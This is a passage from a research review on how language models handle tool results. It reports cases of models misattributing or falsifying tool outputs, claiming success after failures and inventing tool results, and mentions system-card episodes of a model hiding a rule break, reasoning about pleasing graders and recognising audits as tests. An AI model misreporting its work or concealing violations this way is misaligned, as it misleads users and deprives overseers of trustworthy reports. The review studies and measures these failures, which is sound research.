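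### Whether it began as deception

Anthropic concluded that the model wrote 491 because it attended to its earlier calculation, and that its internal state represented the report as misleading only afterwards. The order of events partly supports this, because the model computes from left to right and activity on the tokens after 491 can't have caused it to write 491. But Anthropic doesn't state that the deception features were inactive before the answer. The main evidence is therefore the graph, which explains the number without any feature for deception.

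The graph explains why the model wrote 491 instead of 492, but not why it attributed 491 to the tool. It could have written that the tool returned 492 and that the correct answer was 491. The graph also doesn't explain why the model left the false statement uncorrected. Anthropic describes no correction, even though the model's activations reflected the mismatch immediately afterwards. An uncorrected false statement can mislead even if it began as a retrieval error.

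Researchers could test the explanation more directly by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature in the question and checking whether the model then reported 492. They could also set a problem too long for the model to solve while reading, so that it had no earlier answer to retrieve. If it still replaced surprising results with more plausible ones, the explanation would be incomplete. Anthropic reports neither test for this episode.

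Similar methods have pointed to deception in other cases, which makes the benign reading here more credible. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes rare episodes in which earlier versions of that model broke a rule and then hid it. In one, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned in writing that its submitted answer must not be too accurate. In these episodes, features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the reasoning that led to the act. In the 492 episode, the reported activity came after the false statement, and Anthropic found no comparable plan.

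The summary of findings in the Opus 4.6 card nevertheless calls it "locally deceptive behavior" when the model falsifies the results of tools that fail or respond unexpectedly. The two descriptions are compatible if "deceptive" describes the effect on the user and the case study describes the cause. They also differ in scope. The published graph explains one episode with one wrong number, so it can't show how often the behaviour occurs or whether other misreports have the same cause. If a tool returns nothing, for example, there is no competing number, so a false claim that it succeeded would need a separate explanation.

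If a developer believed the misreport, they would leave the faulty tool in place, and the tool's next error might come on a problem that the model can't solve while reading it.

### A calculator that returned 57

Much weaker models have done the same thing. In an informal, undated blog post, *57 Is Actually 15*, a developer describes giving a rigged calculator to small models such as Llama 3.1 8B. When the calculator returned 57 for 10 + 5, the model reported 15, and when it returned 242 for 100 × 2, the model reported 200. Asked for both results again, the model repeated 15 and 200 but noted that the tool had returned 57 and 242. It could still retrieve the calculator's actual outputs, much as Opus 4.6's activations still reflected the mismatch.

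A rigged clock gave the time as 11:18:19 on Monday, November 26, 2153, and the model reported the same weekday, date and time but changed the year to 2024. A model can't work out the time by itself, so it must have copied most of its answer from the clock. This error would be expected if the tool's output and the model's expectations compete separately at each token, with the expectations outweighing the output only at the year. But nobody traced the model's activations, so the resemblance to the 492 case is only suggestive.

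Two sums and a date, with no count of trials, are too little evidence for the post's claim that this is the default failure of language models. The arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues also contradicts the claim, since their models passed on about a third of the false numbers when the errors were 100% or less. The value of 242 is 21% too high, well within that range.

The post's advice to keep a record of every tool return is sound. A developer can then detect a misquoted number by comparing the answer with the record, without access to the model's activations.

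### Later models

Misrepresented tool results also appear in the training review for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives no rate for them, though it does for some other problems in that review, such as attempts to get around network restrictions, which occurred in about 0.05% of training episodes.

The audit of Mythos Preview has two closely related measures. "Input hallucination" covers cases where the model invents the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. "Disclaiming tool results" covers cases where the model claims to have made up information that a tool supplied, or denies having received a result at all, which is nearly the reverse of the 491 error. Anthropic reports that hallucinated input became less common. But the audit's scores average over whole investigations and combine frequency with severity, so readers can't convert them into a rate.

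A test on more than 100 coding tasks gives a rough idea of how common the problem is in routine work. One of its six scores measured honesty, meaning whether the model based its claims on actual tool output instead of making results up. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview all scored near the maximum, so Opus 4.6 probably doesn't often misreport tool output when writing code. But such tasks may rarely produce the results that matter here, which are those that contradict an answer the model has already worked out.

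The models differed far more when a tool was missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a reader's summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports a test of 500 prompts that required an unavailable tool, such as a database or a way to run code. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8% of its answers, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a tool call and made up its result. Inventing a result is different from misreporting a real one, but the test shows that a near-perfect honesty score with working tools is weak evidence of how a model behaves without them.

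Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports a 0% rate of bad behaviour in a test called "Uncritically reporting flawed results", the first such score for any of the company's models. The name suggests that the test concerns passing on a bad result without comment, which is a different mistake from silently changing 492 to 491. The card's training review doesn't mention misrepresented tool results, which is encouraging, but the review only lists examples, so the omission doesn't show that there were none.

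That review does describe a related problem with a different cause. In about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what would please a grader instead of what the task was meant to achieve. Sometimes it presented an answer its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because of what it assumed the grader wanted. The 0.1% covers several kinds of grader-related behaviour, so presenting such answers must be rarer. In the 492 case, by contrast, the retrieved number was the one the model had calculated itself.

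The available figures for the models released in June 2026 measure how honestly a model reports its own work. Anthropic describes misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, including deception, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and expects the same of Fable 5, which has the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of the system card by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 had already improved on Sonnet 4.6 nearly seventeenfold in a similar test. If the tests were the same, Opus 4.8's rate was about 4%, and the newer model did not improve on it. Dishonest summaries include claims of success after a tool has failed, but a model could write an honest summary and still misquote a number.

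The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran Petri, an open-source audit tool, on models from several developers. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 generally did better than its competitors, including on deception towards the user. None of the six published measures covers tool results separately, so the comparison doesn't show how often OpenAI's or Google's models misreport them. Sethi and colleagues' figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more specific, but they concern cases where the tool returned no usable value to misquote.

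Another weakness of simulated audits is that the model may recognize them as tests. Opus 4.8 consistently rated transcripts of real use as more realistic than fully simulated ones, and a calculator that gets a sum wrong by one is also a sign that the exchange is artificial. A model that thinks it is being tested may report the result differently than it would if it believed the tool was real.

### What the written reasoning reveals

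Opus 4.6 computed 491 while reading the question, before it wrote anything. A model's written reasoning could easily omit such a calculation, and readers would then find no explanation, or the wrong one, for why the model kept its answer.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how much a model's reasoning reveals when a document contradicts what the model knows. It tested eight model configurations on 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. One prompt showed the model its own earlier answer and then a source that disagreed. Another included the same false claim but told the model to answer from its own knowledge. In both, the model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a final answer.

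On the obscure questions, there were 71 cases in which a model followed the document under one prompt and resisted it under the other. Jeripity Venkata converted each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.817 for reasoning that led to the same answer, 0.784 for reasoning that led to opposite answers, and 0.140 for reasoning about different questions.

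In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, an astronomer whom the false document called a politician. Both times it recalled the comet he helped discover in 1965 and his work as a guitar teacher. Under one prompt it allowed that another Tsutomu Seki might have been a politician, and under the other it rejected the claim. It rated its confidence at 4 both times.

Jeripity Venkata concludes from this that the argument is the wrong thing for a monitor to read, but the measurement doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Before comparing the texts, the researcher removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which state which source the model relied on. The similarity score also reflects subject matter, so two passages about the same astronomer will score highly even if they disagree about him in the last sentence. The result does show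 that most of the text consists of recited facts and would look much the same whichever answer followed.

GPT-4o was an exception. Its reasoning differed reliably when its answer did, giving specific facts under one prompt and admitting ignorance under the other. In models that expose both internal reasoning and a user-facing explanation, the internal reasoning was less similar between opposite answers (0.709) than the explanation was (0.787). Most of that gap came from 13 pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude showed no gap. An auditor who reads only the user-facing explanation may therefore miss differences in the internal reasoning.

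Stated confidence was slightly more informative. On obscure questions, models that rated their confidence lower were more likely to follow the document, and models tended to be more confident when they already knew the fact. The second correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

Confidence ratings are also easy to misread when the instructions change. Across all prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had almost no correlation with its choice. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the prompt that told it to use its own knowledge, under which it often followed the document confidently. A more likely cause is a third prompt, which told models to answer only from the document, so a high rating expressed confidence in the document. On obscure questions under just the own-knowledge and conflict prompts, Claude's correlation was a strong −0.587. GPT-4o's correlation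 also strengthened, from −0.227 to −0.726, when the calculation left out the document-only prompt and the well-known questions.

Models also sometimes misstated where an answer came from. When Llama 4 Maverick followed the false document, up to 15.2% of its responses claimed independent knowledge of the false fact, or about 9% after a correction for false alarms. In one case, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and the model wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists. Llama presented a document's claim as its own knowledge, which is the reverse of the 491 error, where Opus 4.6 presented its own result as the tool's.

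The study tested recalled facts, not derivations. In a long calculation, later steps use the numbers written in earlier ones, so the text probably reveals more about where an answer came from, though it may still not explain the final choice. The thinking models that Yang and colleagues tested often wrote down the correct value, noted that it conflicted with their code, and gave the user the false number anyway.

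## Experiments that try to correct the behaviour

Looking inside a model can suggest why it kept its own answer, but changing the behaviour and measuring the effect is a stronger test. If researchers stop a model from re-checking its code's output and it then solves more problems, the re-checking was preventing some correct answers. If it solves as many with fewer tokens, the re-checking only wasted tokens. If it solves fewer, some of the checks were catching real errors.

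This reasoning works only if the intervention changes nothing else, which is hard to arrange. A model that relies more on its code usually also writes code earlier, so a change in its score could have more than one cause.

### Telling the model not to doubt Python

*CoRT*, the paper that named code result distrust, also describes an attempt to remove it through training. Li and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly to reason in prose. With an interpreter available, it wrote code on about half of 100 test problems. When they began its reasoning with a sentence saying it would use several Python calls, it wrote code on 90%.

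But it used the code inefficiently. It often worked through a long calculation in prose and only then ran a program to check it, a habit the paper calls delayed code computation. It often then checked the program's output by hand.

To break both habits, the researchers inserted hints into the model's solution, worded as its own thoughts. When the model began a long calculation by hand, they added "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning" and opened a code block. When it began to re-check a result, they added "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". The model then continued from the hint. A person read the new solution and, if either habit came back, added another hint and had the model continue from there. On one AIME problem about the volumes of two solids, the hints saved about 5,000 tokens.

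Li and colleagues tried using language models to choose where to put the hints, but the choices weren't precise enough. So they placed the hints by hand in solutions to 30 AIME problems and trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to reproduce those solutions. The resulting model attempted 820 more problems several times each. The researchers discarded every attempt that had a wrong answer or showed either habit, then trained the final model on the remaining attempts and the original 30 solutions, 830 examples in total.

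For comparison, they trained the same base model on 800 solutions that R1 had written with only the general opening hint.

| Training of the 32B model | Examples | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, no tool | 0 | 77.5 |
| General hint to use Python | 800 | 81.8 |
| Targeted hints, hand-made solutions only | 30 | 77.8 |
| Targeted hints, with filtered solutions added | 830 | 81.3 |

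The paper's headline gain of 4 points is relative to the model with no tool. The model trained with only the general hint gained slightly more, so the table provides no evidence that discouraging distrust improved accuracy. The final targeted-hint model scored 2.1 points higher than the general-hint model on AIME 2025, but 0.6 to 1.7 points lower on the other four benchmarks.

The targeted-hint model's advantage was efficiency, as it used 40% to 50% fewer tokens than the general-hint model on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter versions of both models, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. On the same exam, the small targeted-hint model used 6,684 tokens per problem and got 41.0% right, while the small general-hint model used 9,891 and got 43.1% right. That is about 16,300 tokens per correct answer for the targeted-hint model and 22,900 for the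 general-hint model.

Using fewer tokens per problem raises accuracy when the token limit is low. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per problem, and before reinforcement learning, the small targeted-hint model solved 22.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 11.0% for the general-hint model.

The token savings can't all be attributed to reduced distrust, because the comparison changes both hints at once, and the hint to start coding sooner would save tokens by itself. That hint clearly had some effect, since 68.2% of programs in the general-hint model checked something the model had already worked out in prose (82.4% in another passage of the paper), compared with 48.9% in the targeted-hint model. Coding sooner may also reduce distrust indirectly, by leaving the model without an earlier answer of its own.

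The training data also differed. R1 generated the general-hint solutions, while the much smaller 32B model generated most of the targeted-hint ones. The weaker teacher could have lowered the targeted-hint model's accuracy, in which case the targeted hints may have helped more than the table suggests.

In October 2025, Li and colleagues published a revised version with the same accuracy figures for these models. It describes the annotation process more fully, but its main comparison still doesn't separate the two hints. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a model can drop much of its hand calculation, including its re-checking, with little effect on accuracy.

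### Scoring the code before trusting its result

A fixed instruction not to doubt Python stays the same whether the program is good or bad. Xu and colleagues, whose audit defined the Tool Ignored error, designed a method that takes the program's quality into account. The method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, requires no training. Each time the model runs a program, the method scores the model's confidence in the code and uses that score to choose which of two sentences to insert before the model continues.

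Let pᵢ be the highest probability that the model gives any token at position i in the code. For a program of n tokens, the confidence score is their geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is at least 0.96, the inserted sentence expresses great confidence in the code and ends with "i should believe the code execution result". If C is lower, the sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning.

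Take two programs of three tokens each, which is unrealistically short but shows the arithmetic:

(0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98)^(1/3) ≈ 0.973, so the model is told to trust the result;

(0.99 × 0.80 × 0.98)^(1/3) ≈ 0.919, so it is told to rethink.

On the 17-versus-18 problem, the code scored 0.974. After the trust sentence, the model wrote that it had made an error in its manual calculations, and answered 17. On the polygon problem, the score was 0.968, and the model answered 8. Both answers were correct, though neither score was far above the threshold.

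In these short programs, one low-probability token is enough to change the decision, but in a longer program it may hardly matter. If 99 of 100 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has a probability of 0.05, the program still passes, with a score of about 0.961. That token might determine whether the program prints a distance or its square. Xu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it is sensitive to low values and doesn't penalise long programs, but the adjustment for length also makes the score less sensitive to a single low value as programs get longer.

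The evidence for the score is that it rises with the quality of the reasoning before the code, as rated by a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps. This is encouraging but indirect, because trust in the output should depend on whether it is right. A more direct check would compare how often programs scoring above and below 0.96 gave correct results.

### Where the gains come from

Xu and colleagues tried the method on eight models and five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The last column below gives the gain without Minerva Math.

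| Model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Gain (points) | Gain without Minerva (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 54.8 | 60.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 55.5 | 61.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| VerlTool-7B | 54.2 | 58.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3 | 61.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0 | 37.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
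| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1 | 55.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Every model improved, which is unlikely to be luck. But the averages give equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes. About two-thirds of SimpleTIR-7B's average gain comes from Minerva, where its accuracy rose from 30.1% to 46.7%. That is a solid result, since Minerva has 272 problems and the rise means about 45 more correct answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and SimpleTIR-7B solved only one more. ReTool-32B has the largest average gain, but 5.2 of its 7.5 points come from nine problems, four on AIME 2024 and five on the 40-problem AMC 2023.

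The paper reports averages of three runs, which should reduce the effect of luck, but some of its AIME 2024 scores may come from single runs. Fifteen of the sixteen scores equal a whole number of problems out of 30, and averages of three sampled runs would often fall in between. The AIME 2025 results do look like averages. Xu and colleagues tested three of the models on that exam and found gains of 4.4 to 6.7 points, or between one and two problems.

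A larger worry is that the uncorrected models scored lower than their developers had reported. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for its own models and collects scores for others, including ReTool. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) also gives scores for its own models.

| Model and benchmark | Published score, no correction | Uncorrected score in Xu and colleagues | Corrected score |
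|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTIR-7B, MATH-500 | 88.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| SimpleTIR-7B, OlympiadBench | 54.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| SimpleTIR-7B, AIME 2024 | 50.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| SimpleTIR-7B, AMC 2023 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| ToRL-7B, AMC 2023 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 72.5 |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2024 | 67.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

In every row, the published score without the correction is higher than the corrected score. SimpleTIR-32B shows the same pattern on all four benchmarks that the two papers share. Differences in sampling, length limits or answer-checking could explain this, and a comparison within one set-up can still be fair. But if something in that set-up was lowering the scores, part of the gain could come from the correction fixing that problem. For example, a sentence directing the model to answer from the output might help a model that would otherwise ramble and spoil its answer.

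The audit provides another check, because the minimum share of problems with a Tool Ignored error is also the minimum gain from fixing them all without doing any harm. These are averages for the four 7B models in the audit:

| Benchmark | Minimum possible gain from fixing every Tool Ignored error (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.5 | 1.7 |
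| Minerva Math | 10.3 | 12.8 |

The Minerva gain roughly matches the gain expected from the audit, but on OlympiadBench the method recovered less than a quarter of the expected minimum. The models may often have ignored the inserted sentence, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some Tool Ignored errors remain. The sentence may also have made models abandon right answers for wrong outputs, which would cancel some of the repairs. A third possibility is that the audit's judge found Tool Ignored errors that weren't there. A net accuracy figure can't separate these explanations, but counting the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong would help.

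The method saved less than *CoRT* did. The paper's text gives savings of 5% to 9% in tokens and 9% to 28% in time, but its table shows 5% to 11% in tokens and 6% to 14% in time.

### The missing neutral sentence

The inserted sentence tells the model how far to trust the result, but it also interrupts whatever the model was about to write. To separate these effects, an experimenter could insert an uninformative sentence in the same place, such as "The program has finished running". If accuracy rose by as much, the interruption alone would explain the gain. Xu and colleagues report no such control.

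They did vary the threshold, which comes close. Nearly every program gets the trust sentence when the threshold is low, and the rethink sentence when it is near 1. Accuracy was lower at both extremes and fairly steady for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98. This is decent evidence that the content of the sentences matters, and that choosing between them is better than always using the same one. It doesn't show how much of the 4 to 7 points a neutral interruption would have produced, or whether the confidence score makes a better choice than a simpler rule, such as trusting short programs.

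### Training that encourages checking by hand

Some models may re-check results by hand because their training left them no alternative. Li, Zou and Liu normally let ToRL run only one program per solution during training. The system ignored any further code, so the model had to finish in prose and could check its program's output only by redoing the work by hand. If this sometimes led to a correct answer, reinforcement learning would have strengthened the habit. Allowing a second program raised the 1.5B version's average accuracy by about 2 points but slowed training. The researchers weren't studying distrust and didn't measure whether it fell.

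Rewarding a model for using the tool can produce calls that don't help solve the problem. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, trained a four-billion-parameter model with a reward that counted a correct answer only if the model had also called the tool. Tool use rose at first. In what the paper calls "interaction collapse", the model then often went back to reasoning at length in prose and running a trivial program at the end to confirm the answer.

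Choosing better examples for the start of training worked better than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate solutions, and compared sets whose solutions each had at most one tool call, at most five, or at least nine. The set with at least nine calls led to the highest accuracy on AIME 2025, although it had only 4,000 solutions, compared with 22,000 in the set with at most one. A model that has learned to work through many small programs needs each result to decide what to run next, so it has less opportunity to finish the problem in prose first.

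### Removing the prose between programs

Hwang and colleagues went further and removed most of that opportunity with THINC, their plan-then-code format. An ordinary trajectory runs

plan, code, output, prose, code, output, prose, answer,

while a THINC trajectory runs

plan, code, output, code, output, answer.

The model has to put any reasoning after the plan into the code.

To teach the format, the researchers showed a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, three examples and had it solve thousands of problems. They kept a solution only if it had the right answer, at least three programs, no program errors, and a plan that took up less than half of the tokens. They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the 12,200 solutions that remained, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

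The format didn't improve accuracy by itself. After imitating the solutions, the 4B model averaged 48.1% on five competition benchmarks, well below its base model's 62.6% when only prompted to use Python. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 78.1%. The evidence for the format therefore depends on a comparison with a model that had similar reinforcement learning but kept its prose.

Hwang and colleagues compared THINC with ASTER-4B, which has the same base model and a similar training procedure and averaged 73.8%. The paper's text gives THINC's lead as 4.1 points, although the printed averages differ by 4.3. THINC also made fewer tool calls per problem (6.1 against 11.1) and used about 12% fewer tokens.

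| Benchmark | THINC-4B (%) | ASTER-4B (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.0 | 78.8 | 7.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 74.0 | 73.1 | 0.9 |
| BeyondAIME | 56.1 | 54.0 | 2.1 |

Four-fifths of the lead comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2026, which have 30 problems each. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages are ±4.4 and ±4.7 points, so they overlap. That doesn't rule out a real difference, because both models attempted the same problems and a problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise. Zhang, He and colleagues report a score of 82.3% for ASTER-4B on AIME 2024, compared with 78.8% in the re-run. Using their figure would reduce THINC's average lead to about 3.5 points.

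The two models also differ in their training data. ASTER learned from 4,000 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, while THINC learned from three times as many by a larger teacher. The number of solutions or the choice of teacher could account for a few points, although Hwang and colleagues describe the conditions as matched. A cleaner test would have one teacher solve the same problems in both formats.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of removing prose, which is broader than the effect of removing distrust. The whole lead could come from fewer arithmetic mistakes in prose, even if ASTER never overruled a correct output.

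THINC doesn't prevent re-checking either. In the published solution to the AIME problem with the answer 70, the first program printed 70. The model then ran four more programs, which recounted the numbers with a different loop, split them into odd and even, derived the count another way, and listed the missing numbers. These checks were no more necessary than many that *CoRT* counts as distrust, but they were less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one because Python did the arithmetic.

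A THINC model could still override its code's results. It can reason in code comments, and each program starts without the previous program's variables, so the model has to write in any earlier values it needs. If the last program printed 17 but the model's reasoning gave 18, the model could write 18 into the next program, and the interpreter would accept it.

### Would a corrected model accept wrong code?

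A model trained to stop rejecting correct results may also stop rejecting wrong ones. The accuracy figures for these corrections come from tests with working interpreters. They include the models' handling of their own faulty programs only as part of an overall score, and they don't measure how the models respond when the interpreter itself returns a false output.

Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration scores the code without considering what it returns. If a faulty interpreter had returned 19 in the distance problem, the program would still have scored 0.974, and the method would still have told the model to believe the result. The method can also tell the model to trust a high-scoring program that solves the wrong problem. The lower accuracy at low thresholds shows that this risk is real, since the only change was that more programs received the trust sentence.

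The hint in *CoRT* is narrower and so probably safer, because it covers only Python's calculations and not the program's logic. But the model may not have learned that distinction. A model trained on hundreds of solutions in which nobody questions an output might learn not to question the logic either. The small change in accuracy suggests that it didn't lose many useful checks, at least on competition problems.

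Training that discouraged every kind of doubt would reduce false alarms, but it would probably also make models catch fewer plausible wrong values, and they already miss many. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks with tools that sometimes failed. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

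There is some evidence that a model can rely on a tool and still notice its faults. *CodeV* (2025) describes a model trained to use the images that its code returns, such as an enlarged part of a photograph. When the researchers tampered with those images, two other models behaved almost as before, which suggests that they hadn't been using the images. CodeV changed its reasoning and next actions much more, and often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. But one kind of tampering masked the image completely, which is far easier to notice than a number that is wrong by 5%.

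Li, Zou and Liu, as well as Xue and colleagues, list cross-checking between methods among the useful habits that emerged from reinforcement learning. In one of ToRL's published solutions, the model reasons to an answer, finds that its program disagrees, and corrects itself. Up to the point of disagreement, the model behaves as it did in the 17-versus-18 trajectory. A fix that stopped models from making this comparison would therefore prevent the good outcome as well as the bad one.

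Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried to push a model in the opposite direction because they worried about models letting code replace mathematical argument. They used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two solutions, to teach it to treat code output as supporting evidence. Its reasoning improved, and its accuracy with the same tool rose by 0.6 points. With Li and colleagues' targeted hints, which encouraged more reliance on code, accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with the general hint. The models and problems differ, but in both cases the training changed how the model worked far more than how often it was right.

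## Observation of agents on longer tasks

A model usually runs only a few programs when working on a competition problem. An agent, a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task, may run code or search for information dozens of times, and later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent had a 1% chance of mishandling each tool result and never recovered from a mistake, it would fail about 18% of tasks with 20 results (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63% of tasks with 100.

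Agents' mistakes build up over a long task roughly as their failure rate per request would predict. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. The paper puts the failure rate at 3% to 6% per request. At 4.5%, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%, and the agents completed a whole chain without a mistake in 39% of attempts.

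That count covers mistakes of every kind. Whether distrust of a tool caused a particular mistake depends on what the agent did after it received the tool's result. The agent may have disbelieved the result, carried on as it would have without it, or taken it into account and then told the user something else.

### Carrying on as before

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents' failures to update on what they observe in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. In a typical case, the agent is looking for a knife and the environment reports one on the table in front of it, but the agent's next thought is that it still needs to find a knife.

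The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured what the model would have answered to a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact. They compared its scores z for the words "yes" and "no", given the history h of the task so far:

β = [z_yes(h) − z_no(h)] − [z_yes(∅) − z_no(∅)]

The second bracket is the same difference calculated with an empty history. Subtracting it removes any general bias towards "yes". They then reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so a positive score always meant a correct answer. They call this score the agent's belief.

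The score was close to zero before the action, strongly wrong after the action but before the environment replied, and slightly better but still wrong after the reply. The wrong answer therefore came from the model's own prediction of what its action would do, and the observation was not enough to reverse it. The order of events resembles the 17-versus-18 trajectory, but the measurement does not show that the agent considered the observation and rejected it.

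The researchers chose cases in which the agent had already overlooked the observation, so a wrong final score was to be expected. The jump after the action is more informative. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the history, the scores became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks. But the description may have contained more information than the original observation, so a corrected belief may not explain all of the improvement.

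The proposed remedy makes the agent write down what it expects, compare that with the observation, and update a written summary. It helped small models most. A three-billion-parameter model trained by imitation raised its score from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action, improved only from 55.7% to 56.4% on familiar ALFWorld tasks.

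An agent can also judge a tool's result correctly and still not act on that judgment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents two-step factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could break. When broken, the tool returned a paragraph belonging to some other question. The researchers asked the seven agents about each result in a separate copy of the conversation, and the agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions.

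The agents often had an answer available. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When forced to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of them, but without being forced it answered only one. The open models' written reasoning agreed with the judgement they gave when asked separately at 87% to 96% of decision points, so the separate question didn't create that judgement.

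Like the thinking models in the arithmetic test, these agents failed to act on what they had worked out. They did not disbelieve good results or overlook bad ones. Telling them to stop after five useless results only partly worked. When the surrounding software enforced the rule, Haiku's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Many agents act wrongly because they never obtained the result they needed. The full benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* has 656 cases, most of which require an agent to look up records before it takes a consequential action. For example, before refunding a charge as a duplicate, the agent must establish that the charge is a duplicate and that it qualifies for a refund.

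The researchers tested five models, each with two sets of supporting software. On tasks with a single action, agents acted before establishing the required facts in 37.0% to 66.9% of the episodes in which they acted. When they established the facts first, they carried out the action correctly in at least 93% of episodes for nine of the ten pairings of model and software, and in 83.3% for the other. This is evidence against distrust as a main cause of failure on these tasks, though these figures exclude episodes in which agents gathered the evidence and then wrongly held back.

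The agents also responded to evidence against acting. In 22 cases, the researchers altered a record so that it ruled the action out, and the probability of acting fell by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. Missing records affected the agents less. They acted in 66 episodes in which the researchers had withheld a decisive record, and in 65 of those they called the tool that should have supplied it, though not necessarily before acting. Oddly, an assurance from the user that someone had already checked the missing record made agents much less likely to act, possibly because it drew attention to the record's absence.

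Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, shows even more clearly that failing to check is different from distrusting the answer. Each task was a small table with one value missing, and the instructions said to treat a missing value as unknown, not false. One tool call would have supplied the value. In 33 of 512 responses, Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without making the call, although the value could have changed it.

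Bronder then restored each of the 33 conversations exactly and added one of three tool responses, which differed by a single character:

- a value that ruled out the model's answer, after which it withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases;
- a value that supported the answer, after which it kept it in 33 of 33;
- a code meaning that no value was available, after which it changed its answer in 0 of 33.

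In these cases, the model updated correctly every time it was given the information it had lacked. The tasks are artificial and short, and Bronder doesn't claim that the rate applies to deployed agents. Gemma 4, tested in the same way, called the tool in all 512 responses, so it produced no unsupported answers to replay.

### Reporting success after a failure

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied model responses to users after a tool had visibly failed. They wrote 100 tasks with fixed failures, such as a missing attachment, a refused permission or a test program that crashed. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people labelled all 3,600 responses. A response counted as false success if it included a claim that the unavailable step or the task had succeeded, and as fabricated detail if it included specifics that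 only the failed tool could have supplied.

The first set of instructions asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the problem. The third required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Share of responses (%) | Ordinary instructions | Transparency instruction | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
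| False success, all six models | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Fabricated detail, all six models | 28.3 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Useful response, all six models | 74.9 | 89.2 | 98.8 |
| False success, Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
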